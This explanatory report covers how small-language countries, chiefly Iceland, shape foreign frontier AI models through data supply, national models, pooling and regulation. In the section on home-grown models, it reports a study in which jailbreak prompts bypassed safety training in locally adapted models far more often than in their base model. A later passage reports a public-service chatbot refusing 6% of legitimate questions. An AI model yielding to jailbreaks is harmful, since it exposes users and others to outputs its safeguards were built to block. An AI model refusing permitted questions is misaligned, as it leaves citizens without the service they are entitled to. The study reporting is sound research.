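# How small-language countries influence the behaviour of foreign frontier AI models

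## How a foreign AI model learns a small language: the case of Iceland

A small-language country is a country or self-governing nation whose main or protected language has between tens of thousands and a few million speakers. Iceland, Estonia, Wales and the Faroe Islands are examples. Many people there now use frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time, to help them write letters, do homework and run businesses. The handful of companies that develop these models, known as labs, are nearly all American or Chinese.

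AI labs have little commercial reason to improve their models in a language with a few hundred thousand speakers, so some governments have taken on part of the work. They collect text and give it to labs, test the models in their own language, and press for answers that fit their laws and customs. Iceland is an early and well-documented case. From 2022 to 2024, its government and Miðeind, a Reykjavík software company, worked with OpenAI to improve the GPT models' Icelandic.

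### Few speakers and little text are different problems

Icelandic has few speakers, but whether it is also a low-resource language, one with little usable digital text however many people speak it, depends on the comparison. *Language Report Icelandic* (Rögnvaldsson, 2023) gives a figure of around 350,000 speakers in Iceland. Hausa, spoken mostly in northern Nigeria and southern Niger, has 80 to 100 million speakers, according to *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues, 2026). Yet there is far more Icelandic text to train on. The European research project HPLT turns web crawls into training text, and its counts for the two languages are directly comparable. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) lists about 1.54 billion words of Icelandic and 153 million of Hausa, which is roughly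 4,400 words per Icelandic speaker and fewer than two per Hausa speaker.

Hausa has even less text outside the big web crawls. Adjovi and colleagues counted about 7 million words of Hausa that they could catalogue by subject, although their total leaves out a large scrape of a Nigerian web forum. Iceland, by comparison, has given OpenAI more than 4 billion words, according to its government. The BBC, Deutsche Welle and China Radio International all broadcast in Hausa, and linguists have documented the language well, but *HausaNLP* (2025), a review of the field, describes open corpora (collected and documented bodies of text) as scarce, scattered and hard to access.

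Newspapers, schools, courts, shops and government offices produce digital text, and in Iceland they all work in Icelandic. This matters more than the number of speakers. Still, Rögnvaldsson classes Icelandic as low-resourced compared with most official languages of Europe, so the label is a matter of degree. The shortage in Icelandic also calls for different work from the one in Hausa, which needs more text but has a market that might one day attract companies. Icelandic already has a fair amount of text and needs a company to make the effort to use it.

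### Where a language gets into a model

A model learns most of its Icelandic in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which it repeatedly predicts what comes next in a very large collection of text. After each prediction, the training software compares the guess with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. The model learns vocabulary, grammar and facts about the world this way, so it learns a language poorly when the collection contains little of it.

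English dominates these collections. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 30 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. English makes up 55% of it, and nearly 200 other languages share the rest. Basque gets 3.2 billion tokens, about one in every ten thousand. Quality is also a problem. Bosnian speakers who read a sample of the documents labelled Bosnian found that about 70% were in another language, mostly Serbian. In the project's previous release, hotel and travel sites supplied 42% of the Icelandic side of the translated text. A lab without Icelandic speakers is unlikely to notice such problems. A country can help by supplying text that its own people have chosen and cleaned, though the lab still decides whether to use it and how much weight to give it.

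Before pre-training, the lab also sets up the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments and gives each one a number. The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, in *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), explains that a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 100,000 fragments. Developers choose them by statistical methods and do not change them once training starts. The text behind those statistics is mostly English, so common English words tend to get their own entry, while the tokenizer splits many Icelandic words into several fragments. Icelandic is also awkward to tokenize because it is heavily inflected and has letters that few other languages share, such as ð, and one, þ, that no other language uses. Rögnvaldsson reports that the main database of Icelandic word forms has about 305,000 dictionary words and 6.2 million forms of them.

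A text split into more fragments takes more computing to process. Suppose a text comes to 1,000 fragments in English and 2,000 in Icelandic. (This ratio is only illustrative; the ministry gives no measured one for Icelandic.) Labs usually charge business customers by the fragment, so the Icelandic text would cost twice as much. It would also fill twice as much of the limited space a model has for a conversation or document.

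The work in attention, the step where the model relates each fragment to the others, grows faster than that, with the square of the length. The English text's 1,000 fragments form one million pairs and the Icelandic text's 2,000 form four million, so the Icelandic text needs four times as much work in this step. Most of the remaining computation doubles. If attention accounts for a share *f* of the work on the English text, the Icelandic text needs 2(1 − *f*) + 4*f* = 2 + 2*f* times as much work in total, or 2.2 times if *f* is 10%. The ratio stays close to two for a short question and approaches four for a very long document.

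A foreign government cannot change a lab's tokenizer, but it can tell the lab what is wrong with it and hope the next model has a better vocabulary.

Post-training comes after pre-training and shapes how the model answers, what it refuses and what tone it takes. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several answers from the model and the lab trains it towards the ones they prefer. A country can supply native speakers to make these comparisons, and they will notice when a sentence is grammatical but reads like a translation from English.

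Deployment instructions come last. These are the text that a product's builder places ahead of the user's conversation, such as an instruction to answer in Icelandic or to use a given list of legal terms. A ministry or a local company can write them for its own service without asking the lab to change anything. They take little work to write, but they don't change the model, so one that is weak at Icelandic declension will keep making mistakes however careful the instructions are. Even without instructions, the language of a question influences the answer to some extent. In *Government of Iceland*, an undated case study on OpenAI's website, GPT-4 is asked how many members sit in parliament. It answers 63, the number in Iceland, when asked in Icelandic, but when asked in English it replies that the number depends on the country and lists several other countries.

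### From a parliamentary resolution to GPT-4o

The Icelandic effort began with a 2012 assessment by META-NET, a European research network, of the technology available for 30 European languages. Icelandic was one of four that received the lowest grade in every area, according to *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2019–2023* (Nikulásdóttir, Guðnason and colleagues, 2020). The Icelandic media took up the story, and in May 2014 the parliament unanimously passed a resolution in response. The resolution told the education minister to appoint experts who would plan how to make Icelandic usable in digital technology, with a timetable, costs and funding. *Mun íslenska lifa af 21. öldina?* ("Will Icelandic survive the 21st century?") (Rögnvaldsson, 2015) reproduces the text.

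The experts asked for 990 million krónur over ten years, including 40 million in 2015 and 90 million in 2016. At first the state offered much less, with 15 million in the 2015 budget and 30 million in the draft budget for 2016.

A second plan followed in 2017, and the government funded this one. A consortium of nine universities, institutions, companies and associations started work on 1 October 2019, with an estimated budget of about 14 million euros for the whole programme. Nikulásdóttir and colleagues wrote that the number of Icelandic speakers is almost negligible in market terms and that software makers seldom support the language. The state would therefore pay for the groundwork, and the consortium would publish everything under open licences that let anyone, including a foreign company, build it into a product. According to the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, in *Language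 Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024), the state spent 1,713 million krónur directly and about 542 million through a research fund from 2018 to 2022. Together, these sums are more than twice what the first group of experts had wanted for a decade.

The programme spent this money on five core projects, none of them meant for chatbots: language resources, speech recognition, speech synthesis, machine translation, and spelling and grammar checking. The ministry later acknowledged that large language models had become far more important than its planners had assumed. Partly by luck, the programme's most useful product for an AI lab turned out to be plain text. The Icelandic Gigaword Corpus held 1.3 billion words when the programme began and almost 2.7 billion tokens a few years later. The programme also reached a compromise with the writers' union that brought book manuscripts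 into the open corpora.

The programme was less successful at getting its results into use. A planned fund to help companies build on them was never set up. Almannarómur, the foundation that managed the programme, had one employee working on it.

In May 2022 Iceland's president, Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, led a delegation to the United States to persuade large technology companies to include Icelandic in their products. *Forseti til Bandaríkjanna* (Office of the President of Iceland, 2022) names the other members: the culture minister, the heads of Almannarómur and of the employers' confederation, the director of Reykjavík University's AI centre, and Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, the founder of Miðeind. They were scheduled to meet Apple and Meta on Monday, OpenAI on Tuesday, and Amazon and Microsoft on Thursday. The OpenAI meeting, half a year before the release of ChatGPT, turned out to be the most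 productive of the week, though Rögnvaldsson's account of the trip lists only the other four companies.

The first result was a trial during the development of GPT-4. In *Head start for Icelandic*, a press release of 14 March 2023, the Government of Iceland called Icelandic the first language other than English to feature in that work. Miðeind had organised 40 volunteers, who had been working on the trial for a few weeks. According to OpenAI, a volunteer gave GPT-4 a prompt, picked the best of its four answers and edited it into the answer the model should have given. The edited answers were then used for further training.

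According to OpenAI, RLHF gets results with just 100 examples, whereas Þorsteinsson's team had earlier trained GPT-3 further on 300,000 Icelandic examples with disappointing results. This is not a fair comparison of methods, because GPT-4 was a much stronger model than GPT-3 and, by OpenAI's own description, was already much better at Icelandic than GPT-3.5 before the volunteers started. A hundred examples may well improve a model's use of a language it largely learned in pre-training, but the Icelandic trial gives no reason to think that they could teach it a language it has barely seen, as is the case with many low-resource languages.

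OpenAI also did not publish scores from before and after the trial. Its case study does show an answer about whether Icelandic babies nap outdoors that still needed correcting after the first round. The content was sensible, but GPT-4 made a grammatical error that a schoolchild in Iceland would have spotted. It wrote "fersk hrein vindur" for "fresh clean wind", using feminine adjectives with a masculine noun.

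The Icelandic side then began supplying text, and by September 2024, according to the ministry, it had made more than 4 billion words available to OpenAI, together with test sets for scoring the models. OpenAI used the Icelandic text in GPT-4 Turbo and in every later model up to that date. In its March 2024 report, the ministry dates this to the launch of "GPT-4" in November 2023. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the ministry must mean GPT-4 Turbo, which fits a headline on Miðeind's website about GPT-4's improved Icelandic, dated 14 November 2023. Four billion words is an enormous amount of Icelandic, but it would be well under a tenth of one percent of a collection of 30 trillion tokens. The ministry does not state at which stage of training OpenAI added the Icelandic or how much weight it gave the text.

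Miðeind also sent comments on the tokenizer, after its experiments showed that the models handled rare letters poorly and split Icelandic text inefficiently. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a larger and more multilingual vocabulary, and the ministry believes that the exchange with Miðeind helped improve the model's support for many languages. The exchange may have helped, but the ministry also names Japanese and Hindi among the languages that English-heavy vocabularies serve badly, and OpenAI had ample commercial reason to improve support for those languages even without Miðeind's comments.

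MIT News reported on the delegation's stop at the university, which confirms the trip. The rest of the account comes only from the participants. OpenAI and the Icelandic government both describe the volunteers and the feedback round. Only the Icelandic side reports the 4 billion words, their use from GPT-4 Turbo onward and the influence on GPT-4o's vocabulary, in a paper that the ministry prepared with Almannarómur and Miðeind. These organisations also used the paper to urge labs, governments and UNESCO to join an international project based on Iceland's approach, and a success story helped their case.

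A team leader at Microsoft confirmed to Reykjavík University that the company had used the programme's open data in its Icelandic speech recogniser. Google has not told the Icelanders whether it used any. An open licence lets a company use the data without reporting back, so a government that publishes this way may never learn how its data was used. The ministry concluded that there is no way to ensure that companies adopt Icelandic, but that most are open to it if it requires little effort or money.

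Iceland has continued to make its language data easier for AI developers to use. In March 2026, Daðason, Steingrímsson and Hafsteinsson (2026) released *IGC2024-Filtered-1*, a version of the Gigaword Corpus prepared for training language models.

### Losing uses to English

Icelandic is not endangered on UNESCO's scale of language vitality, and practically everyone in the country uses it daily. The worry behind all this spending is gradual decline. In his 2015 talk, Rögnvaldsson borrowed a list of warning signs from the linguist András Kornai. First a language loses functions, as another language takes over a whole area of life such as commerce. Then it loses prestige, above all among the young. Finally, its speakers lose competence, and a generation grows up that understands its elders but speaks a drastically simplified version of the language.

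Bad software can cause the first of these. A student who gets clumsy Icelandic from a chatbot will try the question in English, get a better answer, and start in English next time. Companies are also tempted to switch to English. The ministry likens their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting but all end up worse off if everyone does. A firm that runs its systems in English may save money, which puts competitors that stay with Icelandic at a disadvantage.

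Rögnvaldsson made the point more personally in a lecture, *(How) Can Small Languages Survive?*. Speakers of Welsh or Basque are used to their language not working everywhere outside the home. If voice-controlled devices understand only bigger languages, an Icelander could have that experience inside the home as well.

In 1813 the Danish linguist Rasmus Rask wrote that hardly anyone in Reykjavík would understand Icelandic in a hundred years if things went on as they were. Rögnvaldsson opened his talk with this prediction, which proved wrong, and asked his audience whether he too was raising a false alarm. He thought circumstances had changed, though, because streaming services offered unlimited untranslated material and smartphones kept people connected to an English-speaking world at all hours.

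Ten years later, the former prime minister Katrín Jakobsdóttir gave a similar warning that also named AI. She said in an interview in *The Guardian*, reported in *Iceland's language under threat from AI* (Powell, 2025), that Icelandic could fade away within a single generation as AI and English-language media change how people read and speak. She said young people were surrounded by English material, and she did not think Iceland was doing enough. The article also quotes her co-author, the crime novelist Ragnar Jónasson, as saying that Icelanders are "just a generation away from losing this language".

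The ministry and its partners see AI that works well in Icelandic as a large part of the remedy. They expect it to subtitle and eventually dub videos and games for children who are learning to speak. It could also give Icelandic companies a chatbot in their own language and make Icelandic services accessible to the 18% of the population who speak Icelandic as a second language. The Icelandic government's action plan on AI, *Aðgerðaáætlun um gervigreind* (July 2025), gave the state a key role in supporting AI that takes account of the country's society, culture and language.

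Katrín Jakobsdóttir mostly agrees, though she and the ministry differ in how much they expect from AI that works well in Icelandic. She credits Iceland with quickly making AI usable in Icelandic, mentions the education ministry's pilot with the AI lab Anthropic for hundreds of teachers, and wants models trained on Icelandic texts. A model with excellent Icelandic removes one reason to switch to English, which is that the English version works better. It does not help with a teenager who prefers English videos, and it may arrive after the habit has formed. Neither she nor the ministry cites figures on how often Icelanders switch because a tool has failed them, so the size of the effect that Iceland is paying to prevent can only be guessed.

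## Choosing between supplying the labs, building a national model, pooling with others and regulating

Iceland gave text and volunteers to a foreign lab, hoping its models would get better at Icelandic. A small-language country has three other options: build or adapt a national model that its own institutions control, pool data and money with other countries, or regulate what foreign labs sell to its people. Few governments rely on only one of these. Lu, Xu and colleagues, some of whom helped build the national models of Singapore and Switzerland, point out in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) that even these two countries also use commercial models.

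### Supplying foreign labs

One argument for supplying the labs is that people already use their products. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 market report in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together held 88% of the market for selling model access to businesses. A government that launches its own chatbot has to persuade people to switch from those companies' products, whereas better Icelandic in ChatGPT reaches everyone who already uses it.

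This route is also fairly cheap. Iceland had paid for its text collections and language tools for other reasons, and the GPT-4 trial needed only 40 volunteers and a company to organise them.

The weakness of supplying data to a lab is that the lab makes every decision after it receives the data. It can leave the data out of its next model without telling anyone. The big companies replace or retire their models within months to roughly a year, so the country has to check each new version and start asking again if the model handles the language worse than before.

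### Building or adapting a national model

Supporters of national models care about control as well as grammar. A model influences how people see an issue and which conclusions they find reasonable, so Lu and colleagues warn that a government relying on a foreign one may give up control over how sensitive topics such as history and national identity are presented. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from South Korea. An answer from GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, which conflicts with the South Korean government's position, and this helped to set off efforts to build Korean models. A national model would also keep running if a foreign supplier raised its prices or cut off the service.

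Small-language countries cannot match the frontier labs. Arvi Tavast of the Institute of the Estonian Language has compared Meta's $60 billion AI budget with Estonia's entire state budget, which is about a third as large. But a national model can be far more modest than Meta's, and its cost depends mostly on whether the country trains it from scratch or adapts an open model, which anyone can download and modify.

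Switzerland trained its model, Apertus, from scratch. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training it on about 15 trillion tokens took around 6 million hours of processing on specialised chips called GPUs. Singapore built one version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, by taking a Llama model of the same size from Meta and training it further on 200 billion tokens. Including later tuning, this took about 76,000 GPU hours, roughly an eightieth as many as Apertus took.

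Lu and colleagues list figures for two other developers, which paid or assumed about $2 per GPU hour. At that price, the Swiss run would cost about $12 million and the Singaporean one about $150,000, excluding failed attempts and experiments. The research group Epoch AI estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run, which would bring the cost to roughly $14 million to $48 million for the Swiss approach and $180,000 to $610,000 for the Singaporean one. Salaries and data would cost extra. Switzerland also had a head start, because it had just launched a public supercomputer with 11,000 suitable chips and wanted to see what it could do.

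Singapore also trained its first models from scratch, both for the experience and because the licence of Meta's first Llama model ruled out commercial use. When better open models with looser licences appeared, the team switched to adapting them. It went up to 70 billion parameters, then back down to 27 billion because users in the region found large models too expensive to run. These projects advise governments with limited means to focus on post-training an existing open model.

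Even a modest project can go wrong in several ways. Experienced engineers are scarce, and losing one lead engineer can delay a large project by months or years. Data can cost more than planned, as Singapore found when lawsuits over AI and copyright led data owners to raise their prices. The finished system may also work poorly. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot and shut it down after it gave unreliable advice.

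### How home-grown models have performed

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model made in a country such as Norway or Thailand knows more about that country than one made in California. The test covered ten models and six languages, with 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil-service exams. The table leaves out English and shows the home-grown or locally adapted model beside GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, a small general model from Meta.

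| Test | Home-grown or adapted model | Its score | GPT-4o | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3% | 81.7% | 45.9% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2% | 98.1% | 81.9% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% | 37.9% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8% | 72.7% | 47.1% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4% | 95.1% | 62.4% |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o. The Thai and Nordic models, with just 8 billion parameters each, are too small for a fair comparison with GPT-4o. Comparing them with Llama3-8B is more informative, because both are versions of that model with extra local training. Each scored about one point below the original. On the Norwegian test one point is a single question, so the extra training probably did no harm there, but the test showed no gain in knowledge of Norway either.

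Native speakers also rated the models' writing from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it. The Thai model scored 3.0 for fluency when answering questions in Thai, compared with 1.0 for plain Llama, so the local training seems to have improved its Thai. The Nordic model scored 1.3 in Norwegian, below plain Llama's 2.6. These scores are rough because only 15 raters covered all six languages. HyperClovaX, from the South Korean company Naver, did much better than the small adapted models. It was about level with GPT-4o for fluency in Korean and ahead of it on cultural fit when continuing a passage from a Korean novel.

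Local training also seems to have weakened the models' safeguards. Chae and colleagues sent each model 750 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. The jailbreaks worked 15.6% of the time on Llama3-8B, and two to three times as often on the Thai and Nordic versions. The study tested only one method of attack, but a government that adapts a model should still expect to redo some of the safety work itself.

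All ten models are now old, and a national model built in 2026 could start from a much better base. It would still be worth testing any adapted model against the model it came from, because a ministry could otherwise spend a year on local training without learning that it had made no improvement.

National models look better for narrow jobs. Portugal's government portal, gov.pt, has had a chatbot since January 2025, supplied by a large technology company and covering more than 2,300 public services. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, built a competing chatbot that runs on local machines. It uses Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama with extra training in Portuguese. Both chatbots base their answers on relevant pages they retrieve from the portal.

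The researchers wrote 146 direct questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted three wordier versions of each, and the researchers picked one and adjusted it where necessary. Another language model graded the replies from 0 to 5. The open system scored 4.14 on the direct questions and 3.97 on the wordy ones, against 4.02 and 4.01 for the commercial chatbot. The results are nearly tied, but the grader was the Llama model on which Gervásio is based, so it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own.

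Among the simpler versions of the system, plain Llama scored 3.29 on direct questions. Extra training in Portuguese raised the score to 3.53, and document search raised it to 4.14. Document search thus added more than twice as much as the language training, and it is also easier to set up and keep current.

The open system refused 6% of the questions it should have answered because it mistook them for questions outside its subject, an error known as over-refusal. When 100 people used it at once on ten GPUs, one in twenty waited about 30 seconds or longer for a short paragraph. With 500 people, that rose to 89 seconds. Branco and colleagues call the system affordable but do not give a price for either chatbot. A team trying this in Faroese would start from a much weaker position, because Portuguese has more than 200 million speakers and Llama was already decent at it.

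### Pooling with other countries

Several small countries can share engineers and computing time that none of them could afford alone. Nina Teigland of the Language Council of Norway has argued for Nordic models. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish suit this approach because they are so similar that text in one should help a model with the other two. Icelandic and Faroese are more distantly related and would gain less, and Finnish and the Sámi languages belong to a different family.

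SEA-LION is a working example of countries pooling their efforts to build models. Thailand and Indonesia helped to build the data and train the models, and developers in the region have since made their own local variants. Countries can also pool their influence. Singapore and Rwanda developed an AI playbook for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries, mostly with fewer than 10 million people. According to Yew and colleagues, the playbook presents coalitions as the way for small states to combine their demand and talent.

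Pooling lowers each country's costs, but the members must negotiate whose data goes in, who pays for the computing and which language gets attention first. The smallest member can still depend on a bigger partner taking an interest, much as it would with a foreign lab. Shared data is also less reliable when nobody who speaks the language checks it, as with the European collection whose "Bosnian" documents were mostly in other languages. The Nordic model that did so badly in Norwegian came from AI Sweden, a national research centre, and was meant to serve the Nordic languages in general. One small model is not conclusive evidence, but Norway would want its own testers involved in the next one.

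### Regulating foreign labs

A law applies to every company at once, including labs that don't care about the market. South Korea's data protection authority, for instance, investigated the Chinese lab DeepSeek for sending users' data abroad without the required safeguards. Regulating also costs the state little beyond enforcers' salaries.

Regulation is better at stopping companies from doing something than at making them do something well. A regulator can punish a lab for mishandling personal data, but it would struggle to enforce a rule requiring models to decline Icelandic nouns correctly. South Korea also has around 50 million people, whereas a lab that dislikes the rules of a country with one million can leave, and the country's residents would lose more than the lab. Estonia is better placed because it belongs to the European Union, whose AI Act covers a market that few labs want to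 abandon, but it is one of 27 members deciding the rules.

Procurement is a gentler tool. A government can refuse to buy any AI product that fails a test in the national language. This works only if the contract is large enough to make passing the test worthwhile for a supplier.

### Buying sovereignty

Technology companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and language models to governments that want control over AI. Yew and colleagues object that this lets the sellers decide what sovereignty means. They compare the deals with the concessions that gave American and British oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East in the twentieth century. They accept that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to buy a resource and the AI companies are offering to supply one. But a supplier may also take something, such as data. Yew and colleagues recommend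 that governments trace where their data goes and measure how much technology they actually acquire.

Benaich (2025), an investor in AI companies, calls "sovereign AI" political branding and points to the United Arab Emirates, which is spending $20 billion on a project with OpenAI that depends entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure.

The usual reply is that complete independence is the wrong standard. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) says national power in AI increasingly depends on specialising in something that others cannot do without. Partial independence can still be worth paying for. France and Germany are working with the European companies Mistral and SAP on a system for public administration that will run in European data centres, overseen by a board of European nationals. Lu and colleagues also note that a government with its own private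 copy of a commercial model can keep its data in a controlled environment and avoid sudden version changes.

Both sides have a point, and which of them is right in a given case usually depends on the contract. A government gains some independence if it can still run the model on its own machines after the supplier withdraws, but otherwise it has only bought a nationally branded service.

In an article on the news site Vísir on 25 March 2026, "Sjálfstæðisbaráttan nútímans" ("The modern struggle for independence"), Iceland's culture and innovation minister, Logi Einarsson, described AI sovereignty as a nation's capacity to develop, host and influence AI. These abilities are quite different. Iceland has tried to influence AI by supplying OpenAI. Hosting could mean running another developer's open model in an Icelandic data centre, and developing would mean Iceland building or adapting its own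 model.

In *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind*, published in June, Haukur Arnþórsson (2026) called public data a national resource and urged the state to create its own language model. In July, Hafsteinn Einarsson (2026) welcomed the debate that the minister had joined in the spring and took the position stated in the article's title, *Við þurfum ekki að kaupa gervigreindarfullveldið að utan* ("We do not need to buy AI sovereignty from abroad").

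The word "resource" is politically charged in Iceland, where people have argued for decades over who should profit from the country's fish. Unlike fish, text remains available after it is handed over, so Iceland can still train a national model on everything it gave to OpenAI. But sharing the text may have reduced Iceland's bargaining power, since a lab has less reason to pay for text it already has.

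### What each side can offer or withhold

A lab does earn money in small countries. Suppose that 100,000 people in a country of one million pay $20 a month for a chatbot. That comes to $24 million a year, or 0.04% of the Meta budget that Tavast mentioned. Most of these customers would probably subscribe even if the chatbot were clumsy in their language, because they can use it in English. If better language skills brought in another 5,000 customers, the lab would gain $1.2 million a year, and it would weigh that gain, rather than the full $24 million, against the cost of the work.

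Public contracts give a country some influence, but they vary greatly in size. Lu and colleagues cite press reports of a $200 million OpenAI contract with the US Defense Department and a $50,000 one with the Australian government. Contracts with a small country's ministries are unlikely to change a lab's plans by themselves. A contract covering every school in the country would be more attractive and would also give the lab a manageable place to try out an education product.

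A lab's other gains are harder to price. A country can offer clean text from archives and publishers that may not be on the web. Its native speakers can find faults that the lab's own staff would miss. A language with difficult grammar is a good test of whether a method for improving models in small languages works. The lab can also get publicity. OpenAI, for example, has a page about Iceland on its website. Iceland approached OpenAI before ChatGPT existed, when a presidential visit and a proposal for a small language were both unusual. Later countries that make the same offer will find it harder to stand out.

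A country can withhold its unpublished text, contracts, volunteers and public praise from a lab. Withholding text is the most contentious option and raises ownership questions that belong under data licensing. It is also a fairly weak threat. A lab denied Estonian text, for example, will have a model that is slightly worse at Estonian, which will affect Estonians long before it affects the lab's finances.

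The threat is more credible if the country has an alternative. Lu and colleagues argue that even a country with no chance of becoming an AI leader gains bargaining power by building some capacity of its own. A modest adapted model could be enough, even if nobody preferred it to other chatbots, as long as the ministry could cancel its contract and carry on working with it.

It would also be some insurance against losing access for political reasons, a risk that became clear in June 2026 when foreign access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models was limited. Supplying better language data does not reduce this risk, because a model that writes perfect Icelandic is no use to Icelanders who cannot access it. An open model that a country has already downloaded is much harder to take away. It will slowly fall behind the frontier, but a tax office can still use it to answer questions.

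### A plan for a country of one million

Lu and colleagues propose seven criteria for deciding whether to buy or build. The table applies them to an invented country with one million speakers, one research university, no supercomputer and 2 billion words of usable text. Its government wants help with schools, public information and confidential records.

| Criterion | Situation in the invented country | Route that fits best |
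|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Essential services must survive the loss of a foreign supplier | An open model on domestic machines |
| Privacy, safety and security | Health and court records should stay at home, but few local people can test a model's safety | An open model for the records and commercial ones for everything else |
| Cost | Computing for one model costs $14 to $48 per inhabitant from scratch, and less than $1 if adapted | Supplying labs or adapting |
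| Economic and regional development | Local companies need good models quickly, and young engineers need a reason to stay | A mixture of buying and adapting |
| Talent, hardware and energy | One university cannot staff a large training project | Pooling |
| Fit with language, law and culture | Foreign models make mistakes in the language and may assume foreign law | Supplying labs, plus document search |
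| Changing costs and abilities | Any model will be out of date in a year or so | Data and tests that outlast the model |

Training a model from scratch is a poor option, partly because of the cost and partly because the country's own text would be a tiny share of the training data. If each word makes two tokens, the country has 4 billion tokens of text, less than 0.03% of the 15 trillion used to train Apertus. Nearly all the rest would come from the same worldwide text that foreign labs use. In a 200-billion-token adaptation of an existing model, like Singapore's, the country's text would make up 2% of the data, about 75 times the share.

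The government should therefore pay first for collecting text and writing tests, because all four routes use them. It can offer both to several labs. It can also run an open model with document search for its confidential work, and adapt the model further only if tests show that the model's poor command of the language is limiting its results. Ten engineers at an assumed $100,000 each would cost $1 million a year, more than the computing for a Singapore-style adaptation, so sharing the team with neighbouring countries would save more than sharing the chips.

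These options can conflict. An exclusive data deal with one lab would stop the country from supplying others and probably from contributing to a shared model. A promise to writers that their books will stay in the country rules out sending those books to foreign labs. A government that wants to keep its options open has to settle these terms before it hands over any text, because it cannot take the text back afterwards.

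The plan also needs a review date. Lu and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what would trigger a review, such as a change in a supplier's prices or a big improvement in open models. If the next free model from abroad already writes the language well, the country can stop adapting models and spend the money on checking the answers models give its citizens.

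## Assembling and licensing the language data

A country needs a good corpus whether it supplies data to a lab, adapts a model or pools its efforts with neighbours. To build one, it has to find out what text exists, clean what comes from the web, scan what exists only on paper, settle the rights, choose a licence and keep the collection up to date. Estonia and Norway had plenty of text and capable engineers, but both had trouble with the rights.

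### Finding, cleaning and scanning text

The Institute of the Estonian Language, or EKI, coordinates Estonia's national corpus. Its director, Arvi Tavast, told the public broadcaster ERR, in *EKI*, that a text is available only if it is digital, technically accessible and suitably licensed. An inventory can sort a country's texts by which of these conditions they meet. A newspaper from 1935 may need scanning, a ministry's reports may only need exporting from an old database, and a recent novel needs its author's permission.

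Laws and court rulings are the easiest texts to collect, because Estonian copyright does not cover them. But two of the institute's staff, Nisu and Vare (2026), warn in *Eesti keele digitaalne päästeoperatsioon* ("The digital rescue of the Estonian language") that tools built only on such text would write one-sided, bureaucratic prose. They want the collection to include fiction, journalism, everyday speech and slang as well.

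For many languages the web is the largest source of digital text, and Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs recommends that language communities crawl and clean it themselves. Filters designed for English can throw away good text in other languages. For example, a rule that rejects pages with many very long words would remove usable pages in Icelandic and Estonian, which both join words into long compounds.

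One way to select web text is by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it. If the model gives the *N* words of a document the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*). A perplexity of 200 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely words. Very low values often come from repeated boilerplate and very high ones from garbled text or the wrong language.

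Researchers in Norway used this method for the foreign web text in a Norwegian training collection. They took 500,000 to a million random documents from each source, scored them with small models based on Wikipedia, and used the bell curve of scores to decide how many documents of each kind to keep. A country could do the same for its own language, but it should check that the method keeps dialect and forum posts, since Wikipedia is fairly formal.

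Norway is also far ahead in scanning. Its National Library has digitised nearly every Norwegian-language book and about 85% of the country's newspapers. Where scans were poor or articles were paywalled, the researchers got the text from broadcasters and newspaper groups. In Estonia, about 30% of publications are available digitally, according to ERR's *Major media houses restrict access to their content in Estonia's Digar archive*. Since 2017, Estonian publishers have had to give their National Library the digital files of print and online publications, rather than only printed copies, so the library doesn't have to scan them.

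### Iceland's agreement with its writers

Little digital Icelandic text is literary, so the national language programme wanted book manuscripts for its open corpora. Authors and publishers feared that copying would reduce their sales and that models would learn to imitate their style. After talks with the Writers' Union, the programme agreed to cut the manuscripts into fragments of about 500 words and shuffle them. It also omits authors' names by default.

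Under this arrangement, an 80,000-word novel becomes about 160 scattered fragments. Nobody can read the book as a whole, and a model that memorises one fragment does not learn which one comes next. The missing names also make it harder for a model to imitate a particular living novelist.

The protection has gaps. A model could still reproduce a passage of 500 words, which is more than a page of a typical book. A short poem would fit inside a single fragment. A determined person could match some fragments by their characters' names. The agreement also doesn't cover copies of a book that a lab obtained elsewhere.

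The model can still learn grammar, vocabulary and idiom from the fragments, which is probably most of what Iceland wanted from the books. It can't learn from them anything that takes more than 500 words to develop, such as a plot, a narrator's consistent voice or the argument of a nonfiction book. It also learns less about Icelandic literature, because this part of the corpus doesn't link passages to their authors. The ministry gives no measurement of these losses. They seem acceptable, since the model can also learn from long Icelandic news articles and reports, and the books would otherwise have stayed out of the corpus.

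### What European law lets rights holders reserve

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. One lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research without permission or payment, if they have lawful access to them. Rights holders cannot override this exception by contract, as the law firm Sorainen explains in *Digital Copyright Directive (Estonia)* (2024).

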